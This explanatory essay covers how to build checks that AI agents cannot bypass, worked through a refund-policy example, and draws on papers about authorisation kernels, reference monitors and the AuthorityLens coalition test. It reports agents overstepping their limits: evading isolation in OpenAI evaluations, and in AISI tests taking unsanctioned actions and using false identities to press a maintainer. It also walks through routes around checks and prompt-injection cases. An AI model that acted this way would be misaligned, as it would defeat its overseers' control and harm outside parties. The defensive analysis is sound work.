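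A company that relaxes its rules to avoid such complaints can end up with a check that permits nearly everything. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role that grants every assistant the same permissions, whichever customer it is serving. According to *Secure Agents*, Cedar has an analysis tool that can catch some overly permissive policies before deployment. But if the company writes "orders" when it means "this customer's orders", the tool can't detect the mistake.

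One of the defences that Shi and colleagues compared with Progent chose a set of tools for each task and removed the rest, without checking the arguments in tool calls. It let more attacks succeed than Progent did and completed fewer legitimate tasks, because it could only remove a tool or leave it fully open. A support agent needs the refund tool whenever a product arrives broken, so a rule that names only the tool would permit the refund on order 51940 as well as the one for the kettle.

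## When an agent can bypass its own constraints

The same refund rule can be effective in one company's system and useless in another's, depending on what else the agent can do. An agent can bypass a constraint if it can change the check or its settings, reach the same result by an unchecked route, decide whether to call the check, supply the facts the check relies on, or go ahead when the check breaks down. These gaps matter even when the model isn't hostile, because an attacker can exploit them through injected text, and the model itself can exploit them while only trying to clear an error message.

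### The agent can change the check

Suppose the harness reads the $100 limit from a settings file. The agent also has a tool for saving letters to customers, and this tool can write anywhere on the same disk. If a refund fails and the model treats the failure as a fault to fix, it could replace 100 with 5000 in the file. The check would still run as written, but it would now allow refunds of up to $5,000.

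*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared clusters. The agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. Writes anywhere else in the user's home directory always need approval, because changing the agent's own configuration, or the file of commands that runs whenever a terminal opens, could change the agent's permissions.

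The rule protects the right files, but the approval prompt is part of the coding agent's own software. The agent runs under the user's account, so the operating system would allow the write if the prompt failed to appear. Thareja and colleagues evaluated the platform with scientific case studies, which don't test whether an agent could get around the prompt.

An agent that edits its own harness could also weaken it gradually. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives an example in which an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool. A reviewer who saw each change separately might accept all three. To catch the pattern, someone has to compare the current settings with the last version a person approved.

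The refund company can remove this condition by keeping the limit in the refund service, which runs under an account that the agent can't use. The agent may still read the limit to tell customers what to expect. To change the limit, a person has to go through the company's usual code review.

### The agent can reach the same result another way

Suppose the refund tool has a firm $100 limit, but the agent can also issue store credit, which has no limit. When the tool refuses a $400 refund, the agent can give the customer $400 of credit. Or the harness may still have an old copy of the payments key, which a script could use to pay the customer directly. Both routes bypass the limit even though the refund tool's check works correctly.

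*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) recounts a case in which a production agent got past a check on its output by taking the same action through a different tool. The makers of Galileo Agent Control, a product for adding rules to agents, described the case when they launched it.

Combining tools can also give an agent a way around its constraints. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains the MCP standard, points out that the safety of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent also reads text from strangers and can send messages out, an injected instruction could make it leak the emails, even though each tool does only its own job. An agent that can run any command has too many such routes to list. To guarantee that data can't leave, the project recommends network controls or a sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files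 and addresses a program can reach).

For refunds, the company should therefore apply the rule to the result, not to one tool. Refunds, store credit and discount codes would all go through the refund service, which would hold the only copy of the payments key. The network would block connections from the harness to the payments service. Each night, the company could compare the refunds listed by the payments service with the approvals recorded by the refund service. A refund without an approval would reveal a route that nobody knew about, but only after the money had been paid.

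### The agent can decide whether to call the check

A company might put its refund policy in a tool called `check_refund` and instruct the model to call it before every refund. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", so the check would run only if the model called it. If the model skipped the call, the refund tool would still pay.

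Moving the policy to another machine doesn't help if the agent's software can still act without consulting it. Dobrin and Chmiel discuss the Microsoft Authorization Fabric, a design from a Microsoft community blog post. It puts the decision point outside the agent's process, at an endpoint that rejects unknown callers. But the agent's runtime, or an automation beside it, has to request a decision and follow it. The post rightly tells builders to leave no path to the tools that skips this step, but the fabric can't enforce that.

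The company removes the choice by connecting the refund tool only to the refund service, which checks every refund even if the model hasn't called `check_refund` first.

### The agent can supply the facts

Suppose the check runs every time, in a service that the agent can't alter, but the model fills in the request's `supervisor_approved` field. If the model writes "true", the policy will work as written and allow a $400 refund that no supervisor has seen.

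MCP has had to deal with the same problem in its tool annotations. An MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, can label a tool as read-only or possibly destructive. The agent's software may use these labels to decide whether to ask the user before a call, so the server can influence how closely its own tools are watched. A dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files.

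The Model Context Protocol specification requires agents' software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the protocol's post, annotations "aren't enforcement." When the idea first came up for review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how software could use annotations known to be untrustworthy.

Whether to accept a claim depends partly on how much harm it would do if it were false. The post notes that a wrong display name is a nuisance, whereas a false read-only label can remove an approval prompt. By the same reasoning, the refund service can accept the model's warning that a refund looks suspicious, because a false warning only delays a payment. It shouldn't accept the model's word that a supervisor agreed, because a false claim would release a payment the supervisor hadn't approved.

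Looking up the order's owner in the company's database avoids relying on the model, but only if the agent can't write to the fields that the policy reads. Support agents often need a tool for correcting customers' details. If this tool can also change the owner of order 51940 to customer C-208, the agent can make the change and then request the refund. The lookup will return the wrong owner from a database that the company trusts. The company therefore has to protect the owner field as carefully as the refund.

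Logs have the same weakness. Gertler and colleagues point out that an agent that can switch off an approval step could also omit the change from a log it writes itself. They recommend append-only logs in storage the agent can't write to. Even this doesn't guarantee that the log captures every event or that its entries are accurate. The refund service should therefore use the payments service, not the agent's notes, to check how much has already been refunded on an order.

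### The agent can go ahead when the check fails

A check fails open if actions go through when it is unavailable or returns an error. Suppose the harness still has the payments key and waits two seconds for a decision, then pays if none arrives. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If those minutes came in one stretch, the earlier limit of ten refunds plus one a minute would allow 53 unchecked refunds, worth up to $265,000 at $5,000 each.

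The agent may also be able to cause the failure. Five sub-agents stuck in retry loops could send enough requests to overload the service, and a badly formed request might crash it. If the system fails open, either one would remove the limit.

Failing closed prevents this, but no refunds would be issued during the same 43 minutes. An attacker who can't get an unauthorised refund might still overload the check to stop everybody else's. Most support desks can tolerate a short queue of refunds. The choice would be harder for an agent that shuts a valve in an emergency, because blocking the action could also do damage.

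A constraint can also fail open when information is missing. Under MCP's cautious defaults, a tool without annotations counts as one that may change or destroy things, isn't safe to repeat, and interacts with outside systems. But the project admits that agents' software varies in how strictly it follows these defaults. The refund policy needs a similar rule for blank settings. If somebody accidentally deletes the figure 100, the service should treat the limit as zero, so that every refund goes to a supervisor until someone notices.

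### Four requirements for a separate check

Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, which built the Unfireable Safety Kernel, a separate program that authorises an AI system's actions. Their paper sets four requirements for such a program.

| Requirement | What it demands | Bypass it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The agent can query the check but can't write to its code, settings, logic or stored data | Changing the check |
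| Only path | Every consequential action has to pass the check before it takes effect | Using another route, or choosing not to call the check |
| Fail closed | An error, a missing answer or an invalid signature means denial, and the agent won't start without the check | Going ahead when the check fails |
| Externally signed record | Outsiders can verify a log of every allowed action, signed with a key that the check doesn't hold | A compromised check approving things against its own policy |

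The kernel meets the second requirement with four enforcement points in a row. One intercepts web requests before they reach the application, two more sit inside the application, and the last refuses calls locally when the kernel stops responding. A build fails if any point is missing, and another program looks for allowed actions that skipped an expected point.

The signed record helps detect abuse when an attacker controls the check itself. If someone took over the refund service and made it approve everything, every enforcement point would receive a valid approval and let the payments through. But an auditor with the policy and the requests could work out what each decision should have been and compare it with the log. The attacker couldn't produce a false log that passed verification, because a person outside the service holds the second signing key. The audit would expose a $5,000 refund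 on a stranger's order, but wouldn't prevent it.

None of the four requirements covers where the facts in a request come from. The kernel verifies some facts, and in tests it rejected callers that claimed a false role or somebody else's identity. But a kernel that met all four requirements would still approve the $400 refund if its policy relied on a `supervisor_approved` field that the model had filled in.

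### How ARYA Labs tested the kernel

All the published tests come from the developer. In the most realistic one, Dobrin and Chmiel ran the kernel in a replica of their company's production system. The kernel controlled what they call a world model, a program that modifies its own components. They built an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the parts responsible for safety, such as the policy and the kernel itself, and mixed these attempts with harmless changes elsewhere.

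| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the safety-critical parts | 704 | The kernel refused all of them |
| Harmless changes | 296 | The kernel allowed all of them |
| Changes of either type with the kill switch on | 300 | The kernel refused all of them |
| Authorisation requests in three simpler set-ups | 6,240 | No bypass |

The 704 refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. A fixed rule gives the same answer each time, so repeating one type of attack adds little. The variety of attacks matters more. One of the simpler set-ups covered eight types, including forged instructions and attempts to disguise the safety-critical parts, but the adversary could use only methods its designers had thought of. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the count doesn't prove the kernel complete and doesn't cover attacks outside their list. They hadn't yet commissioned an outside team to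 attack the kernel.

They also assumed, without testing, that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key or write to the environment of the component that stores changeable policy. The agent could change the check through either one. They did not confirm that a change the kernel allowed took lasting effect.

The paper includes a machine-checked proof that the kernel fails closed, but the only production code it covers is the function that decides whether to attempt a call when the kernel may be down. The function's three inputs have only twelve possible combinations, and the developers also test each one. They tested the code that handles signatures, the log and the policy, but didn't prove it correct.

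Another result shows why continued testing matters. ARYA Labs first wrote the kernel in Python and then rewrote it in Rust. A sampled comparison before release missed nine differences between the live system and the expected behaviour, some of which affected decisions. A daily test against the live system found these differences on its first run.

### Checks inside a program that hold

Dobrin and Chmiel go further than recommending a separate process. They argue that inputs that influence the agent can reach any control in its address space (the region of memory where its program runs). Research from the 1990s gives a reason to doubt this claim.

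Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, put a reference monitor inside the program it controls, for two practical reasons. Switching between a program and a separate monitor takes time. A monitor in the operating system also detects only the events that pass through the operating system, so it can't easily apply a rule about something that happens within a web browser, for example.

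Suppose a program may read files and send messages, but mustn't send anything after it has read a file. The method works as follows.

1. Before the program runs, a tool called a rewriter goes through its compiled code.
2. The rewriter adds a variable that records whether the program has read a file.
3. Before each instruction that reads a file, it inserts code that updates the variable.
4. Before each instruction that sends a message, it inserts code that looks at the variable and halts the program if it has already read a file.

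The added code protects nothing if the program can interfere with it. Erlingsson and Schneider therefore had to prevent the program from changing the monitor's variables, jumping past the monitor's code, and altering its own code or loading more.

In their version for Intel processors, the rewriter also inserts a check before every instruction that writes to memory or jumps elsewhere in the program. They argue informally that this is enough. If some instruction were the first to defeat the monitor, it would have to be a write or a jump, so a check would come immediately before it. No earlier instruction would have interfered with that check, so the check would run and stop the instruction, contradicting the assumption that the instruction defeated the monitor.

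The Java version relies on the language's rules, which already stop a program from reaching the added variables or jumping into the added code. But the policy must also forbid the program from loading new classes or using the features that let it inspect itself while it runs. *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) calls this approach an inlined reference monitor. One of the two versions it presents performed about as well as Java's built-in access check.

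The Intel version of these monitors made three test programs take between 1.36 and 3.64 times as long to run. It was reliable only for code from a particular compiler, so users had to trust that compiler too. Erlingsson and Schneider didn't think either of their 1999 prototypes could become a practical tool. Catching every relevant event is also difficult. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, describe complete mediation as "non-trivial" when the rewriter has to handle the features of modern object-oriented languages.

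Still, they show that a check can share a program's memory and remain out of the program's control. The claim about address space is therefore too strong. Text that influences a model's output doesn't automatically let the model change the software around it.

Suppose a company's fixed harness code limits refunds to $100. A model that can only write replies, look up orders and request refunds can't get around the limit unless the harness has a bug. But if the company adds a tool that runs Python code inside the harness, the model may be able to change the limit, skip it or load other code.

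Dobrin and Chmiel's examples mostly involve agents that can run code, such as one that replaces a Python safety library while the program is running. Elsewhere they limit their argument to systems with enough access to their own software to bypass the controls in it. With this limit, the argument is correct but close to true by definition. The kernel itself includes an embedded check, a Python library that runs in the application's process and reports each attempt to load code before the code can run.

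A separate process remains the better default for a payments key. To trust the embedded limit, the company would have to check the whole harness and every library it uses, and repeat the check whenever someone added a tool. With a separate refund service, the company can rely on the operating system to keep the two programs apart.

### How an agent can bypass a separate check

All five conditions also apply to a separate check. A company may build a careful refund service but leave the old payments key in the harness, which lets the agent bypass the service. Surapani and colleagues note that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested it, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. A check constrains the agent only if the check controls the credentials or the service that accepts them.

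The agent might also reach the check through an ordinary administrative task. If it helps the company's engineers maintain their servers, its account may be able to restart the refund service with a new settings file. The agent would then control the service even though it runs in its own process.

The boundary between the programs can fail too. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI reported that models in its internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and other organisations' systems.

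Gertler and colleagues distinguish isolation failures from permission failures. An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still delete a file there without permission, while an agent that has escaped is no longer constrained by any approval rule inside the sandbox. The refund company needs both isolation, to keep the agent away from the key, and the refund policy, to determine which payments to make.

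Finally, somebody has to control the check, and in the kernel's design, anyone with the operator's key can sign a malicious policy that the kernel will enforce. Others can detect this afterwards from the signed record, but nothing prevents it. Dobrin and Chmiel have a prototype that requires several people to sign, but it isn't yet part of the finished product.

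## What separates a constraint from authority

People usually distinguish a constraint, which narrows what would otherwise happen, from an authorisation, which must exist before an action can happen. On this view, "block refunds above $100" is a constraint because refunds go ahead by default, while "allow refunds up to $100" is an authorisation because no refund goes ahead unless the rule permits it.

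Yet both rules let the same refunds through and differ only on actions that neither mentions. If the support agent gains a tool for issuing store credit, a system that blocks listed actions will let it issue the credit, while a system that allows only listed actions won't. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, chooses the stricter default and denies every consequential action that the agent's current authority doesn't explicitly permit.

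Wording alone doesn't enforce a limit. If "allow refunds up to $100" appears only in the system prompt, an agent with the payments key can still refund $5,000. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, includes the axiom "Authorization without enforcement is advisory."

Labels are no more reliable. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a limit. The paper calls the limit authorisation, but it assigns the decision on whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval to a separate layer, called behavioural governance. The refund company's policy function puts both rules in one list of conditions. In the paper's proposed design, every consequential action has to pass the governance layer before it runs,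 so a missing approval would stop the refund whether the rule was called authorisation or governance.

### The coalition test

Under the test that Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) propose in *AuthorityLens*, a control changes authority only if it changes which groups of principals can bring about an outcome, regardless of what the control is called. It can do this by making the outcome impossible or by requiring more principals to take part.

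The test has four steps.

1. List the outcomes that matter, such as "the customer receives a $500 refund". This list is the portfolio. Each entry is a result and not a tool call, so every way of reaching it counts.
2. Fix the configuration, which consists of the system's settings and rules. Agents and people may come and go while it stays the same.
3. For each outcome, find the groups of principals that can bring it about under those rules.
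4. Keep only the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are the groups that could no longer bring about the outcome if any member left.

Let *X* be the portfolio, and let *R* be the set of outcomes in it that at least one coalition can bring about. System Authority is the share of the portfolio that the system can achieve:

*v* = |*R*| / |*X*|

For each outcome *x* in *R*, let *m*(*x*) be the number of principals in the smallest coalition. Authority Separation is the average of these numbers:

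*m̄* = (1 / |*R*|) × Σ *m*(*x*), summed over every *x* in *R*

If the system can't achieve any of the outcomes, *v* is zero and *m̄* is undefined.

*m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition that can carry out *x* in at least one situation the configuration allows. Suppose a refund normally needs a supervisor's approval, but the refund service pays without it if nobody answers within an hour. If no supervisor answers at night, the agent can issue the refund alone, so *m*(*x*) is 1 for the whole configuration, however carefully supervisors work during the day.

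Chen and colleagues count a principal as part of the coalition only if the outcome requires that principal to act or make a fresh decision. They treat permissions granted earlier as operating conditions and fixed rules as configuration, so neither adds anyone to the coalition. A language model that reviews each action is therefore a participant, but a service that compares an order's owner with the logged-in customer is not.

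### A $500 refund under three designs

Suppose a customer returns a $500 espresso machine, and the company wants a supervisor to approve the refund. It could have the harness show the supervisor an approval prompt but leave the agent able to use the $5,000 key by another route. It could move the key to a refund service that pays more than $100 only with a supervisor's approval. Or it could replace the key with one that the payments service caps at $100, and keep no other key.

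The table applies the test to a portfolio of two outcomes, a $60 refund and a $500 refund.

| Design | Smallest coalition for $60 | Smallest coalition for $500 | *v* | *m̄* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the harness, key within the agent's reach | Agent | Agent | 1 | 1 |
| Key in a service that requires a supervisor above $100 | Agent | Agent and supervisor | 1 | 1.5 |
| Only key capped at $100 | Agent | None | 0.5 | 1 |

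The supervisor might see the same screen whether the prompt comes from the harness or from the refund service. But if it comes from the harness, the agent can issue the refund without the supervisor's answer, so the two together aren't a minimal coalition.

The refund service requires two principals only if the supervisor's account can't both request and approve a payment. Otherwise, the supervisor can issue a refund alone. A forgotten copy of the key, or an approval field that the model can fill in, would let the agent issue refunds alone again.

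Capping the key doesn't let the agent do anything new, though it gives a lower *m̄* than the refund service does, which might look like a loss of control. The average is lower because it no longer includes the $500 refund, which nobody can make. Chen and colleagues therefore advise reading the two measures together.

The answer also depends on how the company words the outcome. If the outcome is "the customer receives $500 for this order" rather than "the customer receives a single $500 payment", the agent can achieve it alone by making five smaller payments, unless the cap applies to the running total.

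### Rate limits and other rules under the same test

The token bucket described earlier allows at most 70 refunds in an hour. It doesn't affect who can make a single $500 refund. Suppose the company adds "more than 70 refunds in an hour" to the portfolio. If the harness counts refunds and the agent can use the key outside the harness, the agent can still achieve this outcome alone. If the payments service counts them, nobody can, and System Authority falls.

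A rule's name or appearance therefore doesn't reliably show whether it changes authority. Most people would call a rate limit a constraint, but it can change authority, and an approval prompt looks like an authorisation but can leave authority unchanged.

| Rule | If the agent can bypass it | If the service with the only key enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 70 refunds an hour | No change | Nobody can make the 71st |
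| A supervisor approves refunds above $100 | No change | A $500 refund needs the agent and the supervisor |
| Refunds only on the customer's own order | No change | Nobody can refund a stranger's order |

The ownership rule doesn't add a participant, since the agent can still issue the refund for the broken kettle by itself. It prevents the agent from refunding strangers' orders. An independent authorisation check doesn't have to involve a second person or a second model.

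Instructions and training don't change any coalition, because the test counts a refund as possible whenever the system would carry out the model's request.

### Results for three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the test to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Their portfolio has 599 outcomes, from reading private files to deploying software, and each has a strict definition of success. Replacing a password or key, for example, counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

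The researchers studied 13 configurations by reading the products' source code and running experiments with synthetic data. When a product asked for a review, they supplied the approval themselves to find out whether the outcome depended on it. The table gives the main results.

| Configuration | One principal is enough | Needs two | Needs three | Not possible | *m̄* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user or model reviews | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
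| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to those the agent can achieve. The main change is that the agent no longer needs anyone else, so the share of outcomes it can achieve alone rises from 53% to 100%.

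Plan mode restricts the agent much less in OpenCode than in Gemini. OpenCode's version restricts the usual way of editing files but leaves other ways open, and the agent can achieve the same 537 outcomes alone as in Build mode. Gemini's version leaves only 76 possible outcomes.

Gemini's optional model review adds one participant to nearly every outcome, on top of any confirmation the user has to give, but it doesn't make anything impossible. Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user, has a higher *m̄* with model review (1.99) than Default mode has without it (1.86). Whether it is also safer depends on how good the reviewing model is, which *m̄* doesn't measure.

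The figures have a serious limitation. Codex has the same profile whether a person or a model reviews its actions, and an inattentive approver counts as much as a careful one. The testers Anthropic hired together approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, yet each would have counted as a full participant. The figures also show what can happen, not how often it does, and they give every outcome equal weight.

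*AuthorityLens* is a preprint, and its results apply only to the versions the researchers examined. They could also have overlooked a way to achieve an outcome, which would make a system look safer than it is. Finding another route can make more outcomes possible or reduce the number of principals an outcome needs, but it can't rule outcomes out or increase that number. In September 2026 the researchers privately told OpenAI and OpenCode about ways around some of the reviews. They note that this doesn't mean either has confirmed the findings.

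### Sub-agents and replicated authority

Adding agents to a system doesn't necessarily add checks. If the support agent starts five sub-agents and gives each the payments key, any of the six can issue the $500 refund alone. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. The smallest coalition that can issue the refund still has one member, but an attacker now has six agents to try and needs to mislead only one.

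To distinguish replication from separation, they also score each principal. Let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome *x* that includes principal *p*. Principal Authority is

*a*(*p*) = (1 / |*X*|) × Σ 1 / *d*(*p*, *x*), summed over every *x* in *X*

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 for one that needs a partner, and 0 for one where it belongs to no minimal coalition. When the user reviews Codex's actions, the assistant can achieve 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its average score is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

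A sub-agent that inherits the assistant's permissions also scores 0.764, and the assistant's own score doesn't fall. Separation does lower the assistant's score, as in Gemini's Yolo mode, where adding the model reviewer reduces it from 0.916 to 0.468.

A sub-agent's stated role is a poor guide to its authority. OpenCode's sub-agent for exploring code can achieve all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini's equivalent, the Investigator, is limited to reading files and scores 0.115. Reviewers can also have authority of their own. The model that reviews Codex's actions can achieve 134 of the outcomes without the assistant. If the refund company gave its reviewing model the payments key so that it could complete approved refunds, that model could also issue refunds nobody had requested.

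*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority each time an agent delegates. Each permission would name the resource, the operation, any limits on values and an expiry time. A sub-agent handling the kettle complaint would receive permission to refund up to $60 on order 51904. It could still issue that refund without separate approval, but an attacker who misled it couldn't make it refund any other order.

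### Separation of duty

Requiring two parties for a sensitive act is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can then defeat them. Clark and Wilson's 1987 comparison of commercial and military security policies is the classic account of separation of duty, the rule that no one person should control a sensitive operation from start to finish. For example, one employee might enter an invoice and another approve the payment, so neither can pay a fictitious supplier alone.

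Separation may also have to depend on past actions. A company could let supervisors both request and approve refunds, as long as nobody approves their own request. The refund service would then need a record of who requested each refund, because a supervisor's job title alone wouldn't show whether the approval was valid.

Chen and colleagues work out how many parties an existing system really requires, whereas most research on separation of duty starts with a rule and works out how to enforce it. But that number doesn't measure whether the parties would notice different mistakes. Suppose the payments service limits each agent separately to 70 refunds an hour. Two agents can together make 71 refunds in an hour, though neither can alone. The smallest coalition that can do this has two members, as it does with a supervisor, even if both agents run the same model with the same instructions.

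*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses part of this problem by counting the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three of the reviewers rely on the same outdated data, one fault is enough. Adding two more reviewers doesn't help if three approvals still suffice, because those three can still approve the action.

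A refund can have the same weakness. The agent and the supervisor must both agree to it, but both may rely on the order database. If the database wrongly lists customer C-208 as the owner of someone else's $500 order, that one error can mislead them both. The supervisor would be a better check if they used the original receipt or the courier's delivery record. He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations, and have prepared 120 tasks for testing it with real models. The measure covers only faults that somebody has thought to include, so an unnoticed common source makes a group of reviewers look more independent than it is.

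### Standing authority and permission for one action

When a supervisor approves $500 refunds one at a time, each approval covers only that refund, so every refund needs both the supervisor and the agent. If the supervisor instead approves "any refund up to $500", the agent has standing authority, meaning permission that remains in force for later actions. The agent can then issue these refunds alone, because the supervisor's earlier decision has become part of the conditions it operates under.

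Standing authority is often necessary, since few companies would want a person to approve every $60 refund. Shajari separates it into a ceiling, which the company sets, and a current level, which can fall or recover beneath that ceiling as conditions change. Each consequential action still needs its own permission within the current level. For example, the company might normally let the agent refund up to $100 without a person's approval but reduce this limit to zero while the order database is unreliable.

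To catch outdated approvals, Shajari gives the agent's authority a new version number whenever it changes. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, but new evidence reduces its trading limit before the order goes out, and the version becomes 42. The enforcement point then rejects the old approval, and the system must evaluate the order again before sending it. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, so the results don't show how well it would work in other fields.

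Approving one action doesn't raise the ceiling. In the design by Kaul and colleagues, a reviewer can satisfy a rule that requires review, but can't permit an action that the agent's delegated authority excludes. Under a $5,000 ceiling, the supervisor can therefore release a $400 refund but not a $6,000 one, unless someone with the power to change the ceiling raises it first.

Standing authority can also outlast its purpose. Bucci and colleagues argue that a permission should end when the reason for it ends, even if it has not expired. An expiry time only limits how long an outdated permission can do damage.

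*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this principle in a monitor for coding agents. In one task, the agent must change a setting in one file and carry the change over to a second. The monitor grants access to the second file when the agent needs it and withdraws access once the tests pass. The file stays on disk and its name stays in the conversation, but the agent needs a new grant to edit it again.

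Santos-Grueiro compared the monitor with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. The two performed equally well until the permissions were due to end. After that, the monitor rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all ten. This confirms that withdrawal works, but it doesn't show that agents often misuse old permissions, since the experiment was set up to test reuse.

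### Capability wider than intended authority

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a test in which agents could do more than it meant them to do. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of these came from one model.

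No agent escaped its sandbox. An agent could use the same internet connection to download a tool or contact a stranger, and it needed nobody else's agreement for either. The testers intended only the downloads, but they hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no technical control limited the agents to downloads. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, which is close to what Gertler and colleagues call a permission failure.

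The runs don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and an error in some of the prompts led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It is now adding monitoring that can stop an action as it happens, and finer network controls that could allow the downloads while blocking other connections.

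In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer had to approve the change. The agent used false identities to press for approval, and the maintainer refused. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

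## Which failures each kind of check covers

Suppose the company has built all four mechanisms well. The rate limit allows ten refunds at once and then one a minute. A supervisor approves refunds above $100 and any file sent outside the company. The content policy combines written rules with a filter on messages and tool calls. The refund service holds the only payments key and applies the policy function given earlier. The table shows which of eight failures each mechanism would stop.

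| Failure | Rate limit | Approval prompt | Content policy | Independent authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loop repeats the $60 kettle refund | Slows it after ten | No | No | Yes, at the second refund |
| The agent refunds the customer's kettle when she asked about her mug | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Text in a document makes the agent refund $60 on a stranger's order | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
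| Text in a document makes the agent refund $60 on the customer's own order | No | No | Sometimes | **No** |
| A permitted message to a customer contains abuse | No | No | Usually | No |
| The refund policy omits the ownership rule | Caps the loss | Only above $100 | Sometimes | No |
| The policy decision point goes down | Caps the loss | Only above $100 | Sometimes | Yes, if it fails closed |
| Permitted calls combine to give a courier payment details | No | Rarely | Sometimes | No |

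The authorisation check stops the refund loop sooner than the rate limit does. After the first $60 refund, the order has nothing left to refund, so the second request fails. But an agent that looks up the same order all night breaks no rule in the policy function, and only a rate limit or spending cap would stop it.

The check misses the mistaken refund in the second row. The customer owns the kettle and paid $60 for it, so every condition holds even though she asked about something else.

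### An injected request that the user could have made

Suppose a customer asks whether her kettle is under warranty and attaches a photo of another shop's leaflet. The leaflet's small print contains an instruction for any AI agent to refund the order, and the model requests the refund. The request is identical to the one it would have sent if she had asked for her money back, so the refund service pays.

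The loss here is small because the money goes back to the customer's own card. An office assistant can do more damage. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise her emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in her mailbox to an outside address. She has the right to email anyone, so a check on her permissions would let the agent send it.

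A task-specific rule like Progent's would block the outside address by letting the agent email only the manager. But nobody can write such a rule in advance if the user asks the agent to carry out whatever a document says.

### Three permitted calls

As an example of the last row of the table, suppose the support agent also arranges collections of returned goods. The courier is allowed to see customers' names and addresses but not their payment details.

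1. The agent reads customer C-208's record, which contains her address and payment details. It needs the record to handle her return.
2. It writes a collection note and saves it as a file, which it may do for any return.
3. It sends the file to the courier, who is an approved recipient.

If the model copied the payment details into the note at step 2, the courier now has them. A check that evaluates each call separately would allow all three, because each call was permitted.

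Most published test results reveal little about this failure. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, point out that none of the benchmarks they considered builds an attack from individually legitimate steps. A defence can therefore score well on them and still miss the collection note.

### Schneider's limit on monitors

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a run-time monitor can enforce. The monitor observes each step a program takes and stops the program if the next step would break the policy. It has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done with different data.

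He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if three things are true.

- The policy judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. If *Γ* is the set of acceptable runs and *σ*[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of run *σ*, then

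*σ* ∉ *Γ* ⇒ there is an *i* such that *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *Γ* for every continuation *τ*.

In words, every bad run has a point after which nothing can make it acceptable.

| Rule for the agent | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than the customer paid | Yes | The excess shows when the agent requests the refund |
| Send the courier nothing after reading payment details | Yes | The monitor has already recorded the read |
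| Pay every valid refund eventually | No | An unpaid refund could still go out tomorrow |
| Let the courier learn nothing about payment details | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have sent if the details had been different |

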